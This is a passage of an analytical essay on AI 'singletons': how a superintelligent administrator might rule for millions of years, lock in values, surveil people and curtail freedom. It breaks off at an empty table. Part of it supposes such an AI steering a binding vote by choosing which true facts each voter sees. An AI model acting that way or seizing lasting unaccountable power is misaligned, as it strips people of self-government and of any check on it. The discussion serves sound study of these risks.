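Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century. At that rate, civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. An institution run by machines should do much better. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people everywhere mainly because the dust blocks sunlight and kills crops, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. Biological diseases wouldn't affect them. Computer viruses could, but error correction would prevent most of the random copying mistakes that new viruses would need to evolve.

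None of this protects the pedestrians on Old Earth, who still need air and food. The Sysop could survive an asteroid impact that killed them all, so it would have to deflect asteroids mainly for their sake. In one to two billion years, the ageing Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for plants and animals, and in seven to eight billion it will probably swallow the planet. An institution that had halted technology too early to leave the Earth would end by then, which is one reason halting technology works better for millions of years than for billions.

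Rebelling would be much harder than it is now. Regimes often fall because soldiers or police change sides or stand aside, and loyal machines would do neither. Strikes would fail too if machines did all the essential work. Rebels could still try to attack openly, but the institution could prevent this by watching people closely. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning one human-level AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computers with perhaps as much processing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so ten years later the yearly cost per person might be between about $300 and $15,000.

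They think such close surveillance is probably unnecessary. The institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, amassing rival armies, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. An administrator that ran everyone's hardware could do this even more easily. The main uncertainty is hacking, because a single attack might do far more damage in a world with one central authority than in one with many.

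A well-meaning institution's goals could also conflict. Suppose it wants to stay in power, obey the population, and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology then leads people to want a different government, the institution has to give up one of the three. The Sysop would face the same choice if most uploads came to want it gone.

Aliens are the main exception to the argument, since they might already be stronger than the institution when it first met them. Finnveden and colleagues cite models suggesting that such a meeting is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions that make aliens fairly common. The outcome would depend on whether attack or defence had the advantage. For a time, Japan was so isolated that it could almost completely suppress the use of guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A singleton that had frozen its technology for a billion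 years might not get the chance to rearm.

In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach. A singleton that had met nobody by then and controlled those galaxies would never have to worry about outsiders again. However well it was governed, it would still eventually run out of usable energy, because the second law of thermodynamics guarantees that any finite supply runs down. Finnveden and colleagues think that could take trillions of years.

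### What "single" means across a galaxy

Light takes hours to cross the Solar System but about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. An administrator could cope with a delay of a few hours, but to uploads running a thousand times faster than brains, a message from the Sun to Neptune would seem to take more than five months. European governments ruled distant colonies with similar delays in the age of sail, though they lost some of those colonies.

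A singleton could not govern a galaxy by sending orders from a capital, because they would take too long to arrive. If a colony on the far side rebelled, news would take 100,000 years to reach the capital and a fleet would take at least another 100,000 years to arrive, giving the rebels at least 200,000 years to prepare. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, accepts that uploads would have to create a singleton before they dispersed.

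An institution that only wanted to outlive the Sun could settle a few neighbouring star systems and accept communication delays of a few years. If it wanted to settle the whole galaxy, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that each expedition could carry the same error-corrected values and enforce them locally. If two branches had developed different methods by the time they met, they could settle their differences by a procedure that both had carried since they left.

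On this scale, "single" means having the same policy everywhere, with no central command. Bostrom's definition allows for that, since he counts a self-enforcing moral code as a singleton. But the policy has to hold across a galaxy of at least 100 billion stars. If each star had its own administrator, and each administrator had a one in a billion chance of drifting over a million years, about 100 would drift in that time. This is Yudkowsky's repeated-draw problem, applied to local administrators instead of new AIs.

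If attackers had the advantage, neighbouring administrators that kept the original values could defeat one whose values had drifted, but the drifted one might conquer several of them if it struck first. If star systems are as easy to defend as Forethought thinks they might be, a drifted administrator couldn't spread by force, but nobody could remove it either. Most of the galaxy would then keep the original values, though strictly speaking there would no longer be a singleton.

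Loyal branches could also disagree, even if they followed their instructions perfectly. Suppose two branches on opposite sides of the galaxy both meet a new kind of mind, and each wakes an identical judge to decide whether it is a person. The judges could reach different answers because they hear different local evidence. The same kind of mind would then have rights in one place and none in the other for at least 100,000 years.

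### Could it change or decay from within?

An institution that kept thinking about ethics might change its values for good reasons. Finnveden and colleagues admit that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy seriously might end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with. This could happen if there are moral facts to discover, or if beings who reason alike have grounds to cooperate even when they can never meet. In that case, an institution with most other values could keep them only by refusing to investigate some questions.

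This is a good objection to the claim that almost any values could last, but a much weaker one to the claim that a singleton could last. An institution that had reached the shared conclusion would be stable because it would have no further reason to change, though its founders would have had less influence over the result than they expected.

Loyal copies are another weak point. Shulman describes a "superorganism", a group of related uploads who are each willing to die for the group's aims. Testers examine the loyalties of one saved upload, and billions of its copies then staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. A fresh copy from the same file replaces each one after a short period of work, before its experiences have had time to change its opinions. He points out that the same method could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent tyranny.

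Identical copies can still have opposing interests. Forethought imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden and colleagues note that human goals are partly about oneself, so each copy would want its own happiness. If Stalin wanted to be in charge, every copy would too, and each would know exactly how ruthless the others were. A government of copies would be more stable if the original were devoted to a cause rather than to himself.

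Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubts that even devoted copies would stay united on a large scale. The parts of a brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and the members of a team or firm more closely than those of a nation. As parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Replacing the copies can also mean losing skills, since there may be no way to merge what an excellent engineer and an excellent diplomat have learned into one mind. The institution would then have to use a mind that is mediocre at both jobs or keep several lineages that can diverge.

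Hanson also thinks uploads could get most of the benefits of cooperation from property rights, contracts and trade, without having to share values. These disadvantages matter a lot while there are competitors, because a less loyal but more inventive rival could win. They matter less once a singleton has formed, because it can be inefficient without losing to a rival. His objection therefore counts more against the idea that copying would create a singleton than against the idea that it could preserve one.

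Slow decay is harder to dismiss, because having no competitors makes it worse. Large organisations tend to accumulate rules, and people who benefit from them and resist changing them. When a firm decays, a better one can take its customers, but a singleton has no competitor to replace it. In *Directed Culture Trials*, Hanson warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless they find a way to adapt without mass death and fragmentation.

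Resetting individual minds wouldn't fix this kind of decay. A restored judge would still face a million laws, many of which now conflicted, even though each had made sense when it was passed. The institution could also restore an early version of the laws, but it would lose whatever it had learned since, and the same problems might build up again.

Decay would end a singleton only if it left the institution unable to watch for threats or defend itself. Past empires had neighbours and rebels ready to exploit much milder decay. A singleton with loyal machines and no rivals could stay in power even if it became slow, wasteful and bad at nearly everything except protecting itself.

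## What would be locked in, and whether that is bad

Writers on the subject use "lock-in" to mean fixing the future. A singleton could last for a million years without doing this, since it could still change its laws every week.

Finnveden and colleagues say an event locks in a feature of the long-run future if many outcomes were likely before it and far fewer are likely afterwards. Suppose ten constitutions each have a 10% chance of governing the Solar System in a million years. If the Sysop takes over and the chance for one of them rises to 95%, the takeover has locked in that constitution.

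Finnveden and colleagues judge lock-in by how far uncertainty falls for an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still can't predict things like the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born. If anyone's uncertainty counted, a historian could lock in the future just by getting better at predicting it.

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on how some earlier event turned out. Lock-in is path-dependence that is strong and lasting, though there is no sharp line between the two. The side of the road on which a country drives is path-dependent, but it can still change, as it did in Sweden in 1967. A stable outcome need not be locked in. If nearly every civilisation ended up banning torture, whatever happened early in its history, the ban would be stable, but no event would have locked it in.

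Nothing in particular has to stay the same after a lock-in. MacAskill's example in his Forethought essay is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence. Either country's government might change beyond recognition over the following million years, but the two histories could still end very differently.

Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". MacAskill objects that this leaves out a central case, in which rulers could change course at any time but never do. The Sysop could resign tomorrow, for example, but if its goals make the chance of that one in a trillion, its subjects' future is still settled. Finnveden and colleagues add that it is hard to say what options people have if someone created them to dislike certain changes. Nobody would stop citizens designed to love their government from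 voting it out, but it is unclear whether this counts as an option for them.

Finnveden and colleagues admit that defining lock-in by uncertainty has a drawback. A tyrant who freezes his first ideas may reduce uncertainty no more than a society that has thought carefully for ten thousand years and no longer expects to change its mind. Lock-in is therefore not bad by definition, and whether it is bad depends a lot on what gets locked in.

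### Five things a singleton might fix

| What stays fixed | Example | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Who rules | The same Sysop governs for ever | Every law, whenever the Sysop changes its mind |
| The constitution | Nobody may torture a mind | Who holds office, who is rich, what people believe |
| Moral values | Everyone with power cares only about happiness | The form of government, if another form would make people happier |
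| The distribution of matter | The first equal shares stand for ever | What the owners do with their shares |
| The procedure for change | Any other law can change by an 80% vote | Everything else in this table |

A singleton could fix the procedure for making changes and leave everything else open to change. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to change only through a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Yudkowsky's galactic operating system, whose root account is controlled by an 80% majority, could work this way. Its inhabitants could replace the ruler and the laws as often as they liked, as long as the vote remained binding.

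Even a procedure like this favours some outcomes. Under an 80% rule, slightly more than 20% of voters can block changes to the laws in force on the first day, so the people who write those laws have an advantage that may be permanent. A simple majority rule would weaken that advantage but make it easier to take away a minority's protections. Somebody also has to decide who can vote, because otherwise a person could copy herself and outvote everyone else.

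The procedure would also have to forbid its own abolition. If voters can make a law permanent, and each century there is a one in a thousand chance that they do, the chance that it has happened passes 50% after about 69,000 years.

### Why uploads make lock-in easier

MacAskill lists several technologies that would give people more control over the far future, and most of them would work better on uploads than on people with bodies.

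Uploads need not die, so the people in power when uploading arrives might still be in power a million years later. Curing ageing would most extend the rule of dictators who face few other threats. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that Stalin and Mao faced no serious internal threats and ruled until they died. A ruler with loyal machines would also be safe from most threats, so curing ageing could extend his rule by much more than the four years or so that Sandberg estimates it would add for the average dictator. MacAskill adds that immortality gives selfish rulers a reason to care about the far future, because they would be there to enjoy it. An immortal ruler could still change his mind, though, so keeping the same ruler would not by itself lock in his policies.

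Designing citizens would lock in more. MacAskill thinks most people under a permanent dictatorship would be much more likely to sincerely approve of the regime than to secretly hate it, as we tend to imagine. The regime would have designed them to approve, so it would have no need to spy on anyone.

Values could be locked in without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die, and seldom because they change their minds. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on children who don't share all their parents' views. If parents in 1700 had been able to pass on their opinions exactly, most people might still accept slavery. Parents who design a child's values could cause this problem just by being confident that they are right, even if they are neither cruel nor ambitious.

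People could also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot might edit himself so that no evidence could shake his faith, or a party member might make her loyalty irrevocable to prove that it was real. MacAskill expects social pressure to spread the practice beyond extremists. Once a few people have made themselves permanently unable to sympathise with some hated view, anyone who refuses to do the same looks suspicious. Some people would have no reason to ask for their edits to be undone, such as a person who wants to obey a certain teacher and also wants to keep wanting to.

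Minds that can't learn should do badly against minds that can. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, asked whether immortal powers with conflicting values would fight and evolve, leaving the future as open as the evolution of life on Earth. This is a good objection if powers compete. It is much weaker under a singleton, where a mind that can't learn has no competitors, or where defence is so strong that such a mind can stay wrong forever without losing anything.

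Technological maturity, when nearly every possible technology already exists, would remove another source of change: new inventions. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot. The fact that history hasn't settled yet is therefore weak evidence that it never will. But people also change their minds because of arguments, fashions and new religions, which don't depend on new technology.

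Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticizes MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and ignoring the institutions that keep a culture diverse. This is partly right. A law against designing children to agree with their parents would block one of the strongest mechanisms on the list, however good the technology became. But the law would have to exist before the first designed generation grew up, because that generation might see no need for it.

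### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill uses "lock-in escape velocity" to describe a regime that uses each period in power to secure a longer one. For example, a government might secure 10 years in power, then 20, then 40. The term compares such a regime to a rocket moving fast enough that it never falls back. Lock-in can also broaden over time. Leaders might at first secure only their own positions, then lock in particular laws later. Or the whole world might agree on a few minimal moral rules that gradually lead to many more.

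Lock-in might happen gradually, with no particular date, and each step could have a respectable reason. During an intelligence explosion, for example, widespread surveillance might protect the public from home-made biological weapons, but it might also protect the government from public opposition. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the rulers wouldn't have to commit all the resources, have all the technology, or know what they wanted to preserve at the start.

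The point of no return could therefore come long before permanent rule is technically possible. MacAskill thinks values may already be able to reach escape velocity, meaning they last until later technology can make them permanent. In his example, the founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has preserved them, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States develops superintelligence first and builds machines that enforce those values, the founders will have shaped the far future without knowing that such machines could exist.

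Rulers have tried to lock in their subjects' values. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, that killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Mary's attempt failed largely because she died and Elizabeth, a Protestant, succeeded her, which could not happen if the ruler were immortal.

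MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three. He also expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. This second figure is a personal judgement that he doesn't derive. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Suppose the far future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The variance would fall by a third if this century's events moved the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%. That would make this an extraordinarily important century, but most of the uncertainty would remain afterwards.

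### Lock-in without a singleton

Human extinction would lock in a future without people, even if no one ruled the world. It would still leave open whether another civilisation replaced ours. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years Earth has left. He also gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died out.

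Colonists could lock in the absence of a singleton. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of many independent groups that send waves of colonists in different directions. Each colony might keep changing its own laws and values, but no common authority could ever govern them all, because nobody could catch the ships.

The first division of the stars could also be permanent if attackers can't take a defended star system. MacAskill considers several ways to divide them. At an auction, whoever was richest that year could buy control of most of the galaxy. A committee could divide the stars according to some principle, but nobody could correct a bad choice of principle by force. Owners might later sell or give away some stars, but the eventual distribution would still depend heavily on who owned them first.

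If stars belong to whoever reaches them first and all ships travel at the same speed, a country that launched enough ships a week before its rivals could claim every star in the galaxy. The rivals' best hope would be to build faster ships. A ship travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would cross 100,000 light-years about 910 years sooner than one travelling at 99%, so a country with faster ships could start centuries late and still reach the most distant stars first.

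A galaxy of independent star systems could be more varied than one under a single ruler and just as hard to change, so preventing a singleton doesn't guarantee that the future can still be changed.

### Caplan on lasting totalitarianism

In his chapter, Caplan asks whether twentieth-century totalitarian states fell because such states can't last or because the world was lucky. He thinks it was mostly luck. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao starved millions of people to death. It softened later, when conditions were better, because Nikita Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

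He thinks senior officials lost faith in their own system in large part because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime that closed its borders could keep its officials loyal for longer, but it would stop learning from other countries and eventually become weak enough for them to overthrow it. A totalitarian world government wouldn't face this dilemma. Its officials would have nothing to compare it with, and it could stagnate safely because no other country could overtake it.

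Caplan gives the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap genetic tests for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
| The same tests, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
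| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He admits that the numbers are guesswork, and they don't fit well with the rest of the chapter. If a single world state has a 25% chance of becoming totalitarian and the overall chance is only 5%, the chance of a single world state can't be more than 20%. But he also writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means a chance above 50%, his overall figure should be above 12.5%, unless he expects most world governments to leave their member countries formally independent.

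Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger is what it might become once no free country remains outside it. He also thought it very unlikely that one country could keep a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to itself long enough to conquer the rest, though this argument is much weaker if a takeoff lasts weeks.

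A tyrannical Sysop would be less likely to soften than the human regimes Caplan discusses. It never dies, so no successor could relax its rule as Khrushchev did after Stalin, and it doesn't depend on officials who might visit a freer country and come home with doubts. But a Sysop that enforces a few rules and otherwise leaves people alone isn't totalitarian, and Caplan's 25% is an estimate about governments run by people. The history of how human tyrannies soften is weak evidence about how often a machine would become a tyrant.

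Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and warns that people who want to unite the world against some catastrophe may be creating a greater one. But he wrote in Econlib (2008) that readers were taking him too seriously if his chapter made them fear for their own future.

### Waiting before anything irreversible

If the wrong lock-in could be worse than extinction, the obvious response is to wait, as Ord proposes in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself and keep it low. It would then use a period called the "Long Reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best, and act on the answer only afterwards. Hanson's hostile Overcoming Bias post, *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, quotes Ord as saying that people should be confident of the broad shape of their aims before each step that might be irreversible,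 such as genetically improving human biology.

*Long reflection*, an EA Forum topic entry, quotes Ord's proposal that the reflection last "centuries (or more)" and MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. Uploads running at a thousand times normal speed could shorten the wait by doing ten thousand years of thinking in a decade.

Preventing irreversible steps would take a great deal of power. Whoever controlled every launch for as long as the reflection lasted would be a singleton or something very close to one, but whether to have a singleton is one of the questions people were supposed to reflect on first. The singleton would also have to give up its power at the end, perhaps after holding it for a million years.

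The restrictions might also make the reflection worse. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that MacAskill's version would let societies compete by attracting migrants but not through population growth, economic growth or military strength, and that a ban on settling space would eventually limit everyone's resources. Migration provides some evidence about which society is better, but if every society has the same restrictions, nobody can move to one without them to see whether life is better there.

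Some of the most important decisions couldn't wait for the end of a long reflection. If people are allowed to edit themselves to be certain of their opinions, or design children who share them, many participants will stop reflecting within a generation. A long reflection would therefore need early and strict rules about editing minds. Those rules would shape its conclusions, and people would have to choose them before doing much reflecting.

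### Leaving protections open to the next tyrant

MacAskill also describes the worry that refusing to lock in protections against fascism, when you could, might seem "morally reckless" because it would leave society open to a future fascist takeover. He notes that a fascist could use the same argument against leaving society open to liberal democracy. The argument therefore gives everyone a reason to lock in their own values, but it doesn't help determine whose values should be locked in.

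In an earlier passage, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he prefers open-minded values if some lock-in is going to happen anyway, but says that removing the risk of value lock-in altogether would be "even better". Removing the risk would probably require locking in some reliable safeguard against it, because a society with even a small chance each century of falling into a permanent tyranny will almost certainly do so eventually. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values out for good.

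Very little may need to be locked in. Suppose that a ban on torture has a 1% chance of repeal each century, and that after a repeal people have a 50% chance each century of restoring it. Torture would then be legal about 2% of the time, which is terrible but not hopeless. Now suppose that in one repeal out of a hundred, a ruler makes the repeal permanent. After about 700,000 years, torture is more likely than not to have become permanently legal. Over a long enough future, the rare permanent repeals do far more harm than all the temporary ones, so the rule most worth locking in is one that stops anybody from making a repeal permanent.

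That is a reason to lock in the procedure for changing laws, but not most of the laws themselves. The ban on torture is a harder case, because even a temporary repeal would be a disaster for the victims. Locking in the ban would protect them, but its drafters might define a victim too narrowly and exclude some minds for ever. They could let later generations add kinds of mind to those protected but not remove any. A mistaken addition would then be permanent, and people might have to use matter for ever to protect programs that feel nothing.

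## What happens to human freedom

A singleton can by definition defeat any threat to its supremacy, so nobody in its domain may build a power able to rival it. This is the only restriction on freedom that the definition requires. A singleton could add many others, such as a permanent ban on torture, which would take an option away from a few people to protect everyone else. Taxes, censorship and curfews are also optional, and Bostrom allows for a singleton that does little more than guarantee security.

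Most individuals would lose almost no freedom under the compulsory rule. No private citizen today can raise an army that would defeat her own state, so the woman in the scenario already lacks that power. Countries would lose much more, because none could remain independent. In a democratic singleton, people could still vote for a different government, but a province couldn't leave by force.

How far the rule reaches depends on how easily someone could make a rival superintelligence. If that took a project the size of a country, inspectors could watch a few hundred large sites and ignore everyone else. If a home computer could run a rival, the singleton would have to know what every home computer was doing. The singleton might also have to limit what people could build together. If a rival needed a millionth of the Solar System's matter, for example, nobody with an equal share could build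 one alone, but 6,000 people could by pooling their shares.

An upload who made herself more intelligent than the administrator could also become a threat. If the administrator kept improving itself to stay ahead, she could keep becoming more intelligent indefinitely, though she might sometimes have to wait for the administrator to improve first.

Whether people under such an order would be free depends on what "free" means. Four common meanings give quite different answers.

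### Being left alone

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1958) defines "negative" freedom as the area within which a person can act without interference from other people. Being unable to do something doesn't by itself make a person unfree in this sense. Someone who can't jump more than ten feet into the air isn't unfree, because nobody is stopping him.

On this definition, living for a million years wouldn't in itself make the woman freer, because biology was what had stopped her. But Berlin adds in a note that the extent of a person's freedom seems to depend partly on how many possibilities she has, how easy they are, and how important they are to her plans. By that measure she would be much freer. She would also be freer by the narrower definition, because other people would interfere with her much less. Nobody could rob or imprison her, and with her own matter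 to live on she wouldn't need to please an employer or a landlord.

In return, she can't harm anyone. "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows", as Berlin puts it, and almost everyone is vulnerable to somebody better armed. He also insists that freedom given up for a good reason is still lost, so a would-be attacker loses some liberty when the Sysop disarms him, even if he has no right to complain.

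How much freedom people lose depends on what the administrator counts as harm. If it counts only violence and theft, people keep nearly everything they now value. If it also counts insults, bad parenting and talking a friend into a bad bet, it could forbid much of ordinary life while claiming only to protect people from one another.

Surveillance is harder to classify. Watching someone doesn't stop her from doing anything, although people who know they are being watched often behave more cautiously. Berlin thought that the sense of privacy came from the same ideal as negative freedom. A Sysop could let the woman act on every harmless wish and still leave her with no private life.

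Berlin recognised that negative freedom, the absence of interference, doesn't require democracy. A "liberal-minded despot" could give his subjects plenty of it, and Berlin suggested that minorities and creative people may have suffered less persecution in the Prussia of Frederick the Great than in many democracies. If freedom means only non-interference, people might be freer under a well-behaved Sysop than they have ever been.

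### Having a master

Some philosophers think conclusions like this show what is wrong with the definition. They are called republicans, after an old tradition in political thought unrelated to the American party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes the best known of them, Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". Under this definition, known as freedom as non-domination, a person can be unfree even if nobody ever uses the power they have over her.

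The standard example is a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. Suppose the slave learns to read the master's moods so well that the master hardly ever interferes with him. His life has improved, but he does not seem any freer. The woman might likewise go a thousand years without an error message because she has learned what the Sysop allows.

Another example is a colony that its empire mostly ignores. The colonists win independence, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. They face more interference than before, yet most people would say they are freer. By the same reasoning, uploads might be freer under their own parliament than under the Sysop, even if the parliament interfered more.

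Republican political thinkers try to weaken a master's hold over people by reducing his power or their dependence on him. Yudkowsky instead wanted a better master, and warned in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

The Sysop would do better at preventing private domination, which republicans also oppose. Employers, husbands and parents have often held arbitrary power over people who depended on them. People with secure property and reliable protection would no longer depend on them, but everyone would be subject to the Sysop's far greater power.

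Critics reply that "domination" is just an obscure way of talking about how secure people are against interference. If there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the Sysop ever mistreats the woman, she is safer than any citizen of a republic has ever been. Pettit answers that a person who has a master is dominated, even if the master is exceptionally kind.

The critics' case would be strong only if the woman could know that the chance of mistreatment was one in a trillion. Her main evidence would be the Sysop's good behaviour so far, but a Sysop that intended to mistreat her later could behave just as well until then. Citizens who can remove a government don't need to judge its character so accurately.

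A singleton doesn't have to dominate anyone. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses the term "antipower" for the power that people hold over those who govern them, and citizens of a world republic could have plenty of it. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight without dominating her, because he holds the keys on her terms, whereas no one sets the terms on which Yudkowsky's Sysop holds its power.

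Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a much milder arrangement than the Sysop. The superintelligence has a limited mandate and at least tries to fulfil it, and people can suspend it, dissolve it or decline to renew its authority. Rost still concludes that better institutions alone can't solve the problem of domination. To contest a decision, people have to be able to tell that it is arbitrary, but they might not be able to follow the superintelligence's reasons even if it explained them honestly.

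### Is it more like a law of nature?

The best reply to the charge of domination is that a master is someone who could decide to hurt you. Gravity can kill people, but it isn't a master because it doesn't decide to. On this view, the Sysop isn't a master either if its goals make it unable to want to hurt people.

Berlin's work partly supports this reply. In *What is political liberty?*, he writes that the basic sense of "freedom" concerns obstacles caused by a human being's deliberate intervention. Taken literally, this means a Sysop couldn't make anyone unfree, because it isn't human.

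But Berlin's 1958 lecture also covers obstacles that people create indirectly or unintentionally. A man too poor to buy bread may be unfree if his poverty results from arrangements other people made. The Sysop's rules are such an arrangement, because somebody chose the Sysop's goals and every refusal follows from that choice.

The founders of a Sysop could restrict how people use the Solar System for as long as it lasts, much as a will can restrict what heirs do with property. If a will forbids a family ever to sell its house, and the trustees can't make an exception, no living person is dominating the heir, but she still has to live by her dead great-grandfather's decision. English courts disliked this sort of control enough to limit how long a will could restrict property.

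The woman can't change the Sysop's rules or the law of gravity, but only the Sysop's rules would settle questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as which programs count as people and who owns Jupiter.

The Sysop would also have to use judgement, because it would meet cases that its builders never imagined. Every government gives its officials some discretion because no set of rules covers every case. A few fixed rules with no mind administering them, as in Worley's Unix Scenario, would be more like the laws of physics, but they would still apply in situations where they made no sense.

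Republican theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary. On one view, power isn't arbitrary if effective and widely known rules reliably control it. A Sysop that published its rules and could not break them might pass this test. On the other view, the people subject to a power must control it, directly or through others, so even a perfectly predictable Sysop could fail. The comparison with nature therefore defends the Sysop decently, but its founders still look like masters.

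The founders might escape the charge if everyone alive had agreed to the goals. But unlike Andrea, who can get her keys back tomorrow, the founding generation could not withdraw its agreement. Later generations wouldn't have agreed at all. Once the population had doubled, at least half of all people would be living under goals they had no part in choosing.

### Ruling themselves

Berlin separates the question of how far a government interferes with people from that of who governs them. His "positive" freedom begins with the wish to be one's own master, or at least to take part in decisions that control one's life. A person could have extensive "negative" freedom, which is freedom from interference, without having any positive freedom.

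Uploads could still hold elections under a Sysop. But much of what makes elections important now, such as war, crime and poverty, would no longer depend on the result. People might vote only on local customs and public holidays.

The administrator could leave more decisions to the uploaded humans. Rost discusses the principle of subsidiarity, under which decisions should stay at the lowest level that can make them effectively. One argument for it is that communities benefit from governing themselves even when somebody else would do the job better. An administrator that is better at every job would always have a reason to take over one more, so it would need a firm commitment to leave some jobs to humans.

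Even a binding vote might give people little control over the outcome. Suppose six billion people vote on whether to take Jupiter apart, and 51% are against it. The superintelligence could reverse the result by changing the minds of just over 1% of voters, or about 60 million people. It could do this without lying, by choosing which true facts to show to whom. Voters would have real control only if the superintelligence stayed out of the campaign, and they might have no way to check that it had.

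Yudkowsky's later proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, seems to offer a way round this, but Berlin had already attacked the kind of claim someone might make for it. The claim is that people would be governing themselves if an AI acted on what they would want if they were wiser. Berlin accepted that forcing people to do something for their own good may occasionally benefit them, but he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if he were wiser as what he actually chooses.

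Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't depend on that mistake, and if it led to an ordinary legislature, people could still make real decisions. But if an administrator overrules a vote because wiser voters would have voted differently, it takes the decision away from the people who voted, even if the outcome is good.

Knowing best doesn't give the administrator a right to rule. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon knows far more about a patient's heart than the patient does, but still needs permission to operate.

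People who live under a dictator today would have no self-government to lose. In a large democracy, each voter has very little influence, but together voters can vote out a government they dislike. They would permanently lose that ability under a Sysop that answers to nobody.

### Doing things that matter

Suppose a biologist on Old Earth wants to cure a disease that the Sysop could cure in an afternoon. Whether she succeeds makes no difference to the patients. Nobody has stopped her from doing the research, but she has lost the main reason to do it.

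Yudkowsky discusses this loss in *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay about the Culture, the fictional civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels. The Culture's citizens are rich and healthy and usually live for about 400 years, and superintelligent machines called Minds run their major ships and population centres. Citizens can get everything they want within the Culture except a way to feel useful. The Culture tries to provide this by helping less advanced civilisations, but the Minds could do that faster and better too. Yudkowsky compares its people to the children in the Narnia stories, who help the lion Aslan defeat a witch he could have beaten without them.

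He then asks whether people would want the Minds around if they could have the same health, wealth and prospects without them. He suspects many would rather remain the main characters, at least for now. He suggests that people increase their own intelligence gradually, until they can decide for themselves what to do with the galaxy. He would also prefer the first superintelligence not to be conscious. People might then feel less overshadowed, since they don't envy unconscious tools, but the biologist's work would be no more necessary.

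One reader of the essay pointed out that even if others want to grow gradually, at least one person among six billion will want to become a superintelligence immediately, and that person could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. The administrator could limit how fast people improve themselves, but it would then be interfering with people who had harmed nobody in order to protect other people's sense of purpose.

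Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that even AI aligned with people's intentions can leave them with less agency. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends the worry to activities outside work. Exercise loses its practical point if a pill produces the same fitness, and so does study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into your head.

Some activities would still have a point. Only you can keep your promise to a friend, and people still enjoy chess decades after a computer beat the world champion. But nobody ever depended on a chess player's moves the way patients depend on medical research. Yudkowsky complains that even the Culture's most complicated games have no lasting consequences for the players' lives.

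An administrator could leave some problems for people to solve. This would do little harm in mathematics, where nobody would die if it kept a few proofs to itself, but it would be monstrous in medicine. About 60 million people die each year. If the Sysop had a cure for ageing and disease but let human researchers spend ten years looking for it, hundreds of millions of people would die so that the researchers could feel useful.

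### Four cases

The table shows what each meaning of freedom implies in four cases.

| Case | Non-interference | Non-domination | Self-government | Agency that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
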